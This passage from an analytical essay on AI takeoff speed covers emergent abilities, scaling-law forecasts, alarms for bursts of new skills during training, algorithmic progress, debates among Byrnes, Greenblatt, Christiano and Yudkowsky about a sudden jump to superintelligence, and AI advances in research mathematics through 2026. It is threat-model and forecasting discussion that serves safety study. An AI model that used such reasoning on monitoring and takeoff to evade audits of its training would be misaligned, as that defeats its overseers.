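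The discrete-skills model partly supports the 2024 argument. It ranks skills by how often ordinary text requires them, and text rarely requires the skills needed to found a new branch of physics. A language model could acquire one of those skills without visibly changing its loss. But the discrete-skills model also implies that progress slows as the remaining skills get rarer. With α = 0.4, learning twice as many skills takes about twice the parameters and 2.6 times the data (2^1.4). The formula assumes that no skill makes another easier to learn, so a capability cascade would require something the formula leaves out.

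### How far ahead can anyone see a jump?

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried to predict when an ability would appear, using only models that still scored at or near chance. They found that fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of one task, makes an ability appear in weaker models, and that the more examples they used, the weaker the model could be. To make the prediction, they fine-tuned snapshots of a model with 3 billion parameters on different amounts of data and recorded the loss at which the ability began for each amount. They then extended the curve back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt and checked the prediction against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

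The method predicted the point at which the ability appears on MMLU from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model that had it. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for a grammar test and 1.9 for a test of common sense. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for the largest runs, those leads are about six months to a year. Snell and colleagues counted a prediction as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss, which is a generous margin. They estimate that the loss of Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 differs by 0.15 from that of a 325-billion-parameter model, so 0.1 corresponds to nearly a threefold difference in size. Most of their predictions had smaller errors than 0.1.

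Fine-tuning also requires solved examples, and none exist for the problems that matter most to the 2024 argument. Developers could use recently solved research problems instead, but a model might have seen the solutions in its training text.

Another approach uses models that companies have already released. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, fitted a single scaling law to about 100 public models. They assumed that a few underlying abilities determine a model's scores, and that families of models differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. The researchers found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve, which could be predicted from weaker models. They also used GPT-4's results on simpler tests to predict how well it would carry out multi-step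 tasks as an agent.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) are much less optimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39 per cent, followed a simple law linking scores to loss. On the other 28, scores rose suddenly, declined, rose before falling, were noisy, or showed no trend. The 39 per cent is a share of tasks, so it does not mean that 61 per cent of real forecasts fail.

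The two papers disagree partly about what counts as predictable. Lourie and colleagues class an S-shaped curve as irregular because it is hard to extend from its flat early part, where a tiny error in the slope can greatly shift the predicted rise. Ruan and colleagues could draw on models at many levels of ability. Forecasting is harder at the frontier, where nobody has yet trained a stronger model.

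Some of the irregularity comes from the experiments themselves. Scores on a common-sense test rose and fell in one set of models but improved steadily in another, where the test setup differed in details such as the number of answer choices. In one study, scores on a reading test seemed to have no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues expect that better methods may remove some of these problems. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews later work, concludes that choosing the scoring method carefully reduces the irregularity but does not eliminate it.

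An ability is much easier to forecast once smaller models show it to some degree. Snell and colleagues contrast their own forecasts, which reached models trained with four times as much compute, with OpenAI's forecasts of already visible abilities, which reached a thousand times as much. Forecasts from compute alone therefore deserve distrust, as the 2024 post argues, though for a different reason from the one it gives.

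### When only complete answers count

A jump that comes from all-or-nothing scoring can still matter, because real tasks are often all-or-nothing too. A proof with a gap that nobody can fill does not establish its theorem, and a program that crashes at the last step may be useless. In the table above, going from 67 to 90 per cent of digits right raises the share of fully correct answers from 14 to 61 per cent. The second increase is the one that matters to a user who needs fully correct answers. Snell and colleagues observe that the measure of greatest interest may be all-or-nothing.

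The 2023 reply therefore weakens the evidence for one step of the 2024 argument, that ability leaps when inputs rise slightly, but supports the other, that a small gain in ability can greatly increase accomplishment. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that researchers can draw graphs in which the transformer was only a modest improvement on rival designs, yet AI became far more useful in practice.

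Much valuable work does earn partial credit, though. Other mathematicians can use a lemma from a failed proof, and a programmer can repair code that almost works. Partial credit also provides early warning, because an examiner who graded each step of a model's attempted proofs could see them getting closer to complete before the model had solved any problems.

None of these studies links the appearance of new abilities to a particular human level. Word in Context tests a skill most readers use without effort, yet in the 2022 figures models needed about 100 times as much compute for it as for three-digit sums. Models clearly gain abilities in a different order from the one in which people find them difficult. A good student could also do well on most of the tests, so they could not have revealed a jump near Einstein's level.

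### Watching a training run

These results make it hard to follow the 2024 post's advice to audit a model when it improves unusually fast in training. Developers who watch only the overall loss will probably miss a rare but important skill that appears suddenly, while those who watch hundreds of separate tests will nearly always see a jump in at least one. If 500 skills each appear once during a run with 150 evenly spaced snapshots, more than three will appear, on average, between consecutive snapshots. Developers would soon ignore an alarm that went off for any new skill.

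A more useful alarm would count how many skills appear in the same interval. If the 500 skills arrived independently and at random times, a dozen or more would appear together in only about 3 per cent of runs. A grokking cascade should produce such a burst, and developers could test for it without knowing in advance which skills to expect. They would need a wide range of hard tests, scored with partial marks where possible, and frequent snapshots of the model. Fine-tuning some snapshots might reveal an ability before it appeared unaided.

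Even this alarm would sound only after a model had gained the skills, and it would miss any skills that nobody had thought to test. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that, because there may be thresholds, people should act well before AI is slightly better than humans at everything. Developers would also have to keep testing after the main training run, since DeepSeek's model made its large gain in competition mathematics during a later stage of trial-and-error training.

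## Whether some learning methods gain more from the same computing power

Most of the experiments on sudden learning used transformers or small networks like them. The 2024 post's other explanation for Einstein is that brains may gain more than transformers do from a small change in inputs, at every level of ability, without a cascade or a threshold. Existing AI methods also differ in how much they gain from extra compute, and researchers have measured some of these differences.

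### What a steeper scaling law means

Until 2017, the standard network for text was the LSTM (short for "long short-term memory"), which reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary of what came before. A transformer can look back at every earlier token. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained both kinds of network on the same web pages. LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers of the same size did, but they predicted later tokens, which had more text before them, less accurately.

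Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the gap changes with compute. No model can predict text perfectly, so they subtracted an estimated minimum loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the excess. With C as the number of arithmetic operations in training, they found

transformer: excess loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: excess loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067).

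The transformer's scaling law is steeper because its exponent is larger. Doubling the compute cuts a transformer's excess loss by 6.2 per cent and an LSTM's by 4.5 per cent. The difference compounds, so halving the excess loss takes about 1,700 times the compute with a transformer and 31,000 times with an LSTM. In the team's experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

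Both curves are straight lines on logarithmic axes, so neither method has a level at which progress speeds up. A steeper law reduces the inputs needed for a given improvement at every level, from beginner to genius. Doubling the inputs would halve the excess loss only if the exponent were 1, about 11 times the transformer's. Replacing the LSTM with the transformer raised the exponent by only about 40 per cent. However, loss is not a direct measure of ability, and a small cut in loss may bring a large gain in what a system can do.

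Hyperparameters seem to matter less within a single model design than the 2024 post suggests. Kaplan and colleagues kept the number of parameters fixed and varied the ratio of a transformer's width to its depth by a factor of 40. The loss changed by only a few per cent, about as much as their scaling law predicts from doubling the compute.

### How much past progress depended on scale

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They trained networks of 1.6 to 29 million parameters with and without particular innovations, then extended the fitted curves to the amounts of compute used in 2023. The innovations accounted for a 3,360-fold reduction. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, a better division of compute between model size and data 3.7, and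 the smaller changes together 2.6. The first two factors grow with compute, and they make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, roughly the scale of the experiments, the total reduction might be only 20-fold.

These figures are rough because the team extrapolated its curves to tens of thousands of times more compute than it had used. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter gives a total as low as 485 or as high as 35,860.

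Even so, the result partly conflicts with the pattern of many small improvements that Hanson expected and that Genewein and colleagues described, because one insight, the transformer, produced most of the measured gain. But the gain came gradually, because the transformer appeared when training runs were small and its advantage grew as companies bought more compute.

A method with a steeper scaling law could cause a jump if somebody discovered it late. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) describes a world where nobody had invented the transformer. If somebody then built one in 2026, even a bad version might use compute 100 times as efficiently as an LSTM, and a good one 1,000 times. Training compute has recently grown fourfold a year, so a 1,000-fold gain would equal about five years of progress. The gain would arrive all at once, without self-improvement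 or any threshold near genius.

Forethought uses the example to argue that such discoveries are hard to miss for long, since the advantage becomes more obvious as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that researchers could still miss one, because they usually test ideas on small networks and would probably reject a method that does worse there, even if it would do better at a larger scale.

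Much of the rest of the progress may have little to do with learning methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained model designs from 2019 to 2025 on public collections of text from the same years, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Judged by scores on ten fairly easy tests, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the usual term "algorithmic progress" is therefore a bit of a misnomer. But Patel and Han think better designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments cannot measure.

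### How people learn from so little text

The best evidence for a very different learning method is how few words people learn from. Someone who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour while awake takes in about 200 million by age 18. Alibaba trained its Qwen 3 models on 36 trillion tokens, about 180,000 times as many.

The comparison is partly unfair. Children also see, touch and move, and they start with a brain that evolution has shaped. They use what they already know to learn new things quickly. People took under 2 minutes to finish a simple video game, but over 20 when researchers redrew it so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and spikes. But extra sensory data can't be the whole explanation, because most of it is visual and people born blind are no less intelligent.

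Size may also help, since a brain has around 150 trillion connections and larger networks learn more from each example. How much more can be estimated from a formula that Gundlach and colleagues take from an earlier study of language models:

excess loss = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. (The minimum loss in this fit is 1.69.) A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens has an excess loss of 0.25. An infinitely large model would need 320 billion tokens to match it, a little under a quarter as many. With a person's 200 million, even the infinite model would have an excess loss of 1.95. The formula may fail so far outside the range of the data behind it, but if it is even roughly right, making transformers bigger will not bring them close to human data efficiency.

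Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* proposes that brains are enormous networks that learn with very large, noisy updates. Such a learner would memorise little and perform badly until late in training, then settle on a solution that generalises very widely. This would combine the 2024 post's two explanations, since the learner would be more efficient than a transformer and would improve suddenly. Gwern's proposal is about how to build such networks and does not show that brains work this way.

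Learning from less data doesn't necessarily take less compute. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program, learns a model of each game and uses it to plan. After about two hours of play per game, it beat a human baseline on 15 of 26 Atari games, but it did a lot of computation for every moment of play. A brain-like method might similarly need few examples but still require a large data centre.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden takeoff

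Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects the opposite. He believes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, that language models lack it, and that a method containing it would need very little compute. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as about 100 million repeating units that all learn in much the same way. A small genome specifies the whole brain, and people with this same brain design invented farming, science and computers. Neuroscientists have many theories of how the cortex works, but nobody has turned one into a program that can do what the cortex does.

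Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could also train it from scratch. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of GPT-4's, or about 2 × 10²² operations. Ten data-centre chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 23 days, roughly in line with the couple of weeks he expects. He bases the estimate on his views about what the brain computes, and does not defend it in the essay.

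He also expects that it will take very little work to get from a method that is clearly relevant to human-level AI to one that is superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at figuring things out in nearly every field. He guesses 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas the forecast AI 2027 implies millions. He expects this step to take 0 to 2 years. At the low end, a single training run would pass both points within about a week.

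The argument for such a short gap depends on how language models differ from brains. Language models learn mainly by imitating human text, which gives them useful abilities early. Byrnes thinks a brain-like system would have to work out its own understanding, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created a grammatical sign language without having one to copy. Anything that could stop such a system from becoming superintelligent would probably also stop it from doing useful intellectual work, so its developers would have solved the hard problems by the time it looked impressive.

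His analogy is AlphaZero, which started from random play. Building a program that could learn to play as well as a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level took little more than extra training. A brain-like AI should likewise pass through the human range without stopping, since its developers could add neurons, run it faster and make many copies that share what they learn.

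None of this requires self-improvement, because recalcitrance in Bostrom's formula would be so low that ordinary human effort would be enough. Byrnes accepts that the AI might also start improving itself, but thinks this would only shorten an already short period. His claim differs from the 2024 post's because nothing special happens near Einstein's level, and the system would go from obscurity to beyond human genius in one continuous rise.

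### What could slow such a method down

Byrnes considers the objection that developers would use tricks such as extra size and speed early, to make up for other weaknesses, leaving no unused tricks to cause a jump at human level. He replies that the AI would then need to have a weakness that let it do impressive things but kept it short of superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He cannot think of one and challenges others to name one.

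Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied in a comment under the essay that the first versions of a new method would be inefficient and might need 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts. Developers would run them in large data centres, perhaps combined with language models. He expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that can automate large parts of AI research. He also objected that the core of a modern language model is simple enough to explain in a 30-page guide, yet took many years to develop.

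Greenblatt also estimated that AlphaZero's progress from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play, a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations, took between 30 and 300 times more compute. At Redwood Research's preferred rate for AI in general, 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute, the same gain would take nearly 40,000 times more.

Whether this is a serious obstacle depends on how much computing power the first human-level AI needs. If it fits on one graphics card, hundreds of companies could afford 300 cards, and the largest could afford 40,000. If it already fills a data centre, a 300-fold increase would take several years at recent rates of growth. Much of Byrnes's argument therefore depends on his compute estimate, which he does not defend.

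In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer itself and good settings for it, improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have made training less than 10 times as efficient. A recent program called nanochat matched OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 for $73 instead of about $43,000. Byrnes suggests that this roughly 600-fold saving might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning methods and 2.5 from better use of the hardware. He concludes that researchers quickly get close to the best a method allows, and would do the same with a newly discovered one.

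The same evidence could support Greenblatt's view. If better learning methods brought less than a tenfold gain in about eight years, a new method that began 1,000 times less efficient than the brain might take decades to catch up. The history of the transformer cannot settle this, because nobody knows how far the transformer still is from the best possible method.

### Weaker versions and past discontinuities

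Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" gives the general case for gradual change. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse, and that system would already transform the economy. He therefore expects world output to double over four years before it first doubles within a single year. If a modest improvement were worth a fortune, many companies would already be competing to find it, so one project would rarely find a huge gain that all its rivals had missed.

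In their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky accepted that every invention has forerunners but denied that they must have nearly the same effect. An hour before the Chicago reactor first sustained a reaction, it was almost able to do so but produced no useful power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but the prototypes were not just aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower. AlphaGo combined mostly familiar techniques, yet it broke the trend of progress in computer Go. Yudkowsky also doubted that weaker AI would show up in economic statistics, because regulators could, for example, keep self-driving cars off the road however well they drove.

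These examples show that an almost complete invention can be useless, but they don't show how often that happens. AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps and found ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at earlier rates on at least one measure, along with 53 smaller or less certain jumps. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, a material discovered in 1987 that superconducts at much higher temperatures than earlier ones, and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858 far larger than any before it. The *Great Eastern* resulted more from a decision to build on a new scale than from a new insight. Because AI Impacts searched for likely jumps, its list overstates how common they are.

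Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much money at stake, but he argues that some simple ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, went unused for a long time, and that the cortex proves an important learning method remains to be found. The cortex does show that such a method exists, but not that its first artificial version would be complete or need little computing power.

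Hanson thought single ideas seldom mattered much in AI. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which compares the two men's predictions with later events, quotes his judgement that "new architecture deserves only small credit for recent success". He expected ability to come mainly from vast stores of knowledge and computing resources. According to the review, he was right about hardware. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the deep learning boom in 2012, succeeded largely because its creators used graphics chips to train a much bigger network. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer.

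Hanson's record on methods was worse. He thought Cyc, a huge database of facts that people entered by hand, was a promising approach, but neural networks have since far outperformed it. He was also too dismissive of architecture if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72 per cent of the gains they measured, on a logarithmic scale. Yet that change needed enormous amounts of compute to produce large gains, as Hanson would have expected. A brain-like method would break this pattern only if it both came from a large insight and needed little compute to run.

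### Byrnes's argument after the results of 2026

Byrnes assumes that language models will not reach superintelligence, whatever training or tools companies add, and says he won't argue for this. He uses the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, to explain how a valuable method could remain undiscovered. He wrote in 2025 that a million-dollar prize had not produced a proof, but that the difficulty of finding one did not mean it had to be complicated. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's language model, Claude.

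The example still shows that clever people can miss a solution for a very long time. But a language model helped to find this one, which weakens two of Byrnes's other claims. He wrote that imitation naturally limits language models to existing human knowledge, and it's now clear that this limit doesn't hold in mathematics. Companies also train these models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so the models no longer rely on imitation alone. His broader premise is still open. One of his tests of general intelligence is founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue, and nobody can check each step of that the way a computer can check each step of a proof.

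Byrnes also predicted that language models would help find the next method only the way search engines and programming tools do. That now looks doubtful, since a system that can contribute to a famous proof might also contribute to a new theory of learning. If such a system did much of the work of finding the method, the jump would come from AI-assisted research, which is the weak form of the self-improvement loop, even if the method needed no further help from AI after its discovery.

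His conditional argument is stronger. People learn from a tiny fraction of the text that models need, so a more data-efficient method exists, and if it also takes little computing power to run, a sharp takeoff would not require self-improvement. Progress in language models may even make the jump look more sudden. Byrnes pointed out that a new method will attract little attention or money until it can do things that language models cannot. Language models keep improving, so a rival method might now have to surpass the best human mathematicians before most people noticed it.

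## AI in research mathematics, 2025 to 2026

Between mid-2025 and late 2026, AI systems solved several hundred open problems, some of them with help from mathematicians. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics is the first research field in which AI has publicly passed through the range of ability of the best humans, so it comes closest to a direct test of the 2024 argument.

### The record

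The table gives the number of problems solved out of those attempted, and the cost of the computing, where outsiders know them.

| Date | Problems | Solved | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | International Mathematical Olympiad | 5 of 6 | Unknown |
| February 2026 | First Proof research questions | At least 5 of 10 | Unknown |
| May 2026 | Unit-distance conjecture | 1 of an unknown number | Unknown |
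| August 2026 | Long-standing open problems | 10 of an unknown number | About $2,000, successes only |
| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes problem | 1 of an unknown number | At least $15 million |
| October 2026 | Open problems across mathematics | 372 of about 4,000 | Roughly $100 to $1,000 per result |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | 1 of an unknown number | Unknown |

The Olympiad is an annual contest for the world's best school students. Experimental language models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five problems, with one submission each. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* reports that OpenAI's core team was three researchers who worked for two months, and credits the result to letting the model think for hours instead of seconds.

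First Proof gave AI developers a week to answer ten research questions whose answers mathematicians had found but not published. The Sociable reports that publicly available models confidently gave proofs for all ten, but only two were correct. An unreleased OpenAI model did better. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), staff sometimes suggested that it retry promising strategies, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. The model was still in training, and it could solve two of the questions at first and at least three more as training went on.

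The unit-distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, is to find how often the same distance can occur among n points in the plane. In May 2026 another unreleased OpenAI model found arrangements that exceeded the limit he had conjectured. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls the result the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and mathematicians substantially improved its result within weeks.

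In July, public models began to do similar things. According to an essay by Alberto, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the 50-year-old cycle double cover conjecture in an hour. Nine days later, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. Claude Fable 5 had found the counterexample on its own.

OpenAI's ten results of August came from Astra, a model it had not yet released. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions would cost about $2,000 at the prices of its public model. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Willison (2026) reads this as the cost of each solution, but OpenAI's wording suggests it is the total for all ten. The estimate excludes failures, and an OpenAI researcher said the company had tried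 other major problems without success but did not say how many. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help.

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's model proved that they can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) puts the computing cost at $15 million or more. The proof built on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Others dispute OpenAI's account of who contributed what.

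In October OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 research problems, and it posted results on 372 of them. OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases, so the model fully solved about 6 per cent of the problems it tried. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took an average of about three hours of computing on its ChatGPT Pro service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert this very roughly to between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much, including them makes the cost per result about 11 times higher.

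The Riemann hypothesis took much more human guidance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes choosing an approach that combined two ideas from a simplified setting, then steering Claude to the right general setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the journalist Konstantin Kakaes contrasted Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with October's results, most of which came from a single prompt. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Grey Enlightenment (2026), arguing that an ordinary $200-a-month subscription would not have been enough, points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing power the work took.

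### Reliability before new ability

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the Olympiad result showed greater reliability but no new ability. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, gave difficulty ratings of 5 to 25 to the five problems the models solved, and 50 to the one they failed. Google's AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. AlphaProof, a specialised program, solved one rated 40 in 2024, and a language model solved one rated 30 in May 2025. The contest happened to include no problems rated between 25 and 50, the range where a new ability could have been seen.

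The models produced five complete proofs without a logical gap, and had only one attempt at each. Long proofs depend on this kind of reliability, which has continued to improve. In February, eight of the ten First Proof answers from public models failed. Within four days of the October release, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its results and repaired 14 others, according to Leech and colleagues. The comparison favors the later model because OpenAI chose which results to publish, but the difference is very large.

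### Forecasts that failed within months

In January 2026 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who follows AI closely, judged that models could solve problems at about the level of a contest problem. Alberto notes that the unit-distance result had made this judgment obsolete by May.

Litt had also made a bet in March 2025 with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu. Besiroglu would win if, within five years, AI could write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for at most $100,000 each. Litt gave him three-to-one odds. In August 2026, Litt conceded, though no such paper had yet appeared. Mowshowitz reports that Litt said he had been wrong about which capabilities such a paper requires.

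The announcement of a solution to the Riemann hypothesis surprised people even after the successes of the summer. As late as July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus put a solution in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement it put one in 2035. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters there do not update their predictions, so they probably expected a solution somewhat earlier than those dates, though still well after 2026.

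Such mistakes are not evidence that ability jumped. Litt's explanation is that he had underestimated what a given level of ability could accomplish, which concerns the other link in the 2024 argument. Someone who makes that mistake will be surprised even if ability rises steadily.

### Continuous measures over the same months

No single measure of mathematical ability covers the whole period. FrontierMath, run by Epoch AI, is a set of very hard problems with known answers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in early 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50 per cent of the main set and 38 per cent of the hardest tier, including one problem in that tier that no model had solved before. GPT-5.4 Pro came out before the famous results, so its successors started from an already high level. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that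 addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, so scores from that summer cannot simply be added to the old series.

METR's time horizons show rapid growth outside mathematics. METR estimated in August 2025 that GPT-5 had a 50 per cent chance of completing software tasks a little over two hours long. Flare's *Anthropic Mythos, AI, and Cybersecurity* gives 16 hours at the same success rate for Claude Mythos in 2026, and three hours at an 80 per cent success rate. The 50 per cent horizon therefore rose about sevenfold, though METR changed its set of tasks in between. Models released between those two had intermediate horizons, so growth looks fast, with no obvious break.

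Steady growth could have been enough to produce this progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, and Redwood Research prefers a rate of 1.2 standard deviations of human skill for each tenfold increase. At those rates, AI gains 1.6 standard deviations in the 16 months between the Olympiad and the Riemann proof, enough to go from a level of talent found in about one person in 30,000 to one found in about one in 90 million. AI would cross the gap between the 2024 post's great professor and its Einstein in ten months. Both rates are rough, and the second comes mostly from exam results, but they show that AI could pass through the top of the human range very quickly without a threshold.

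### Three explanations

The surge has at least three possible explanations, which make different predictions.

| Explanation | Success rates by difficulty | Fields without quick checking |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold near expert level | Models just below it solve almost no hard problems, and models just above it solve many | A similar jump at about the same time |
| Steady improvement through a dense band of problems | Rates fall gradually as problems get harder, and rise gradually from model to model | Steady improvement, with a surge only where many open problems are about equally hard |
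| Problems that suit the method | Rates depend less on how hard people find a problem than on whether known tools can solve it | Much slower progress |

Many mathematicians have called the change a phase transition, which suggests a threshold. The best evidence for a threshold is the difference between models released a few months apart. The quantum computing theorist Henry Yuen had worked for years on how quickly players' chances fall when they must win many copies of a quantum game at once. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), he says that GPT-5.5 made little progress on the problem a month before Astra's solution appeared.

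However, older models could do more than their records showed. After OpenAI announced its ten results, Alpöge gave the same problems to Claude Fable 5 with a generic prompt and no internet access. It solved five within a day, apparently including Yuen's. The mathematician Elliot Glazer concluded that Astra was not a step change beyond GPT-5.6 Sol, although he thinks Sol was one. If he is right, any jump most likely came in the early summer of 2026, between GPT-5.5 and Sol. Yuen may also have given GPT-5.5 less time or a worse prompt than OpenAI gave Astra.

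Mowshowitz calls the situation an overhang, meaning models could already prove things nobody had asked them to prove. He argues that finding a solvable problem is harder than solving one someone else has picked. Alpöge's test therefore shows that Fable had much of the necessary ability, but not that it would have matched Astra across a long list of unsolved problems.

OpenAI's First Proof model also fits poorly with the idea of a threshold. While it was still being trained, its researchers saw it solve one more question, and then another two days later. Crossing a threshold for research mathematics in general should have brought several questions within reach together, though five questions are too few to rule out such a threshold.

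### A dense band of open problems

The success rates fit a gradual decline with difficulty fairly well. AI solved 83 per cent of the Olympiad problems, at least half of the First Proof questions and 9 per cent of October's open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports a harder test under controlled conditions. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 open Erdős problems on his list for their interest and difficulty. Each model had $300 of computing per problem and no human help, and had to write its proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and four other models solved none. The results on the easier tests came from weaker models, so a single recent model would show an even steeper decline.

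The gap between two problems solved and none is weak evidence of a threshold, because a rival exactly as good as GPT-6 Astra would have about a one in eight chance of solving none of the 68.

Steady improvement can produce a surge in solved problems. Suppose each problem behaves like a chess opponent with a fixed rating. A model rated 800 points below a set of 4,000 equally hard problems would solve about 40 of them. Successive gains of 200 points would raise that number to about 120, 360 and then 960, roughly tripling it at first.

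There is also a reason to expect such a band just above expert level. Mathematicians have already solved most of the problems they could solve with reasonable effort, leaving many just beyond their reach. A system below that level can solve thousands of problems without solving any open ones. Once it passes that level, the same steady improvement lets it start solving open problems that accumulated over a century or more.

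This is close to what the 2024 argument predicts, since a small gain in ability near the top produces many new results. But the level of ability at which this happens depends on what people have already done. If mathematicians had been less able, the surge in new results would have come earlier, from a weaker machine.

OpenAI's decision to pose 4,000 problems at once added to the effect. Leech and colleagues note that the 9 per cent success rate is well below the 45 per cent OpenAI had announced earlier. A company can greatly change its success rate by choosing which problems to pose, and it can publish hundreds of results in a day by saving them up. The rate of publication is therefore a poor guide to how fast ability grew.

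Some results also led to others, as in a capability cascade. Within days of the unit-distance result, related techniques solved other important problems. One of October's papers proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where there should be none if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and four other papers in the release cite it. Another proved that no procedure can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions, and relied on two other new results. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof begins with an OpenAI result announced on the same day. These links are few compared with the 372 results, though nobody has counted them carefully enough to say how close mathematics is to a self-sustaining run.

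### Problems that suit the method

Language models are trained on far more mathematics than any person could read, so they can combine tools from fields whose experts rarely talk to each other. The unit-distance counterexample is a clear case. Yuen likewise found that Astra's proof started from his own 2016 paper and overcame its limits with techniques that specialists in another field probably knew. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) states that, as of July 2026, even the most impressive AI contributions had applied known techniques. The Riemann proof may go beyond known techniques, but it too draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

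AI also benefits when a problem has been neglected, because an unsolved problem that almost nobody has attempted may be much easier than its age suggests. Mowshowitz observes that everybody considered the ten problems of August important, but few people had worked on them. One insider he quotes joked that when AI solves a problem in his field, it has usually beaten the one person who seriously tried it in the last decade.

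Quick checking makes repeated attempts worthwhile. A model with a 5 per cent chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, and Lean can quickly identify a correct proof. The same model would be far less useful in a field where an expert needs a week to judge each attempt. Checkable answers also help during training, as they did for DeepSeek's model.

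This explanation has limits, because the models did more than try a huge number of possibilities. Leech and colleagues found that most of October's results were general proofs and only 21 per cent were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching and then easily test. The computing budget was also too small for the teams of thousands of agents that OpenAI had used before.

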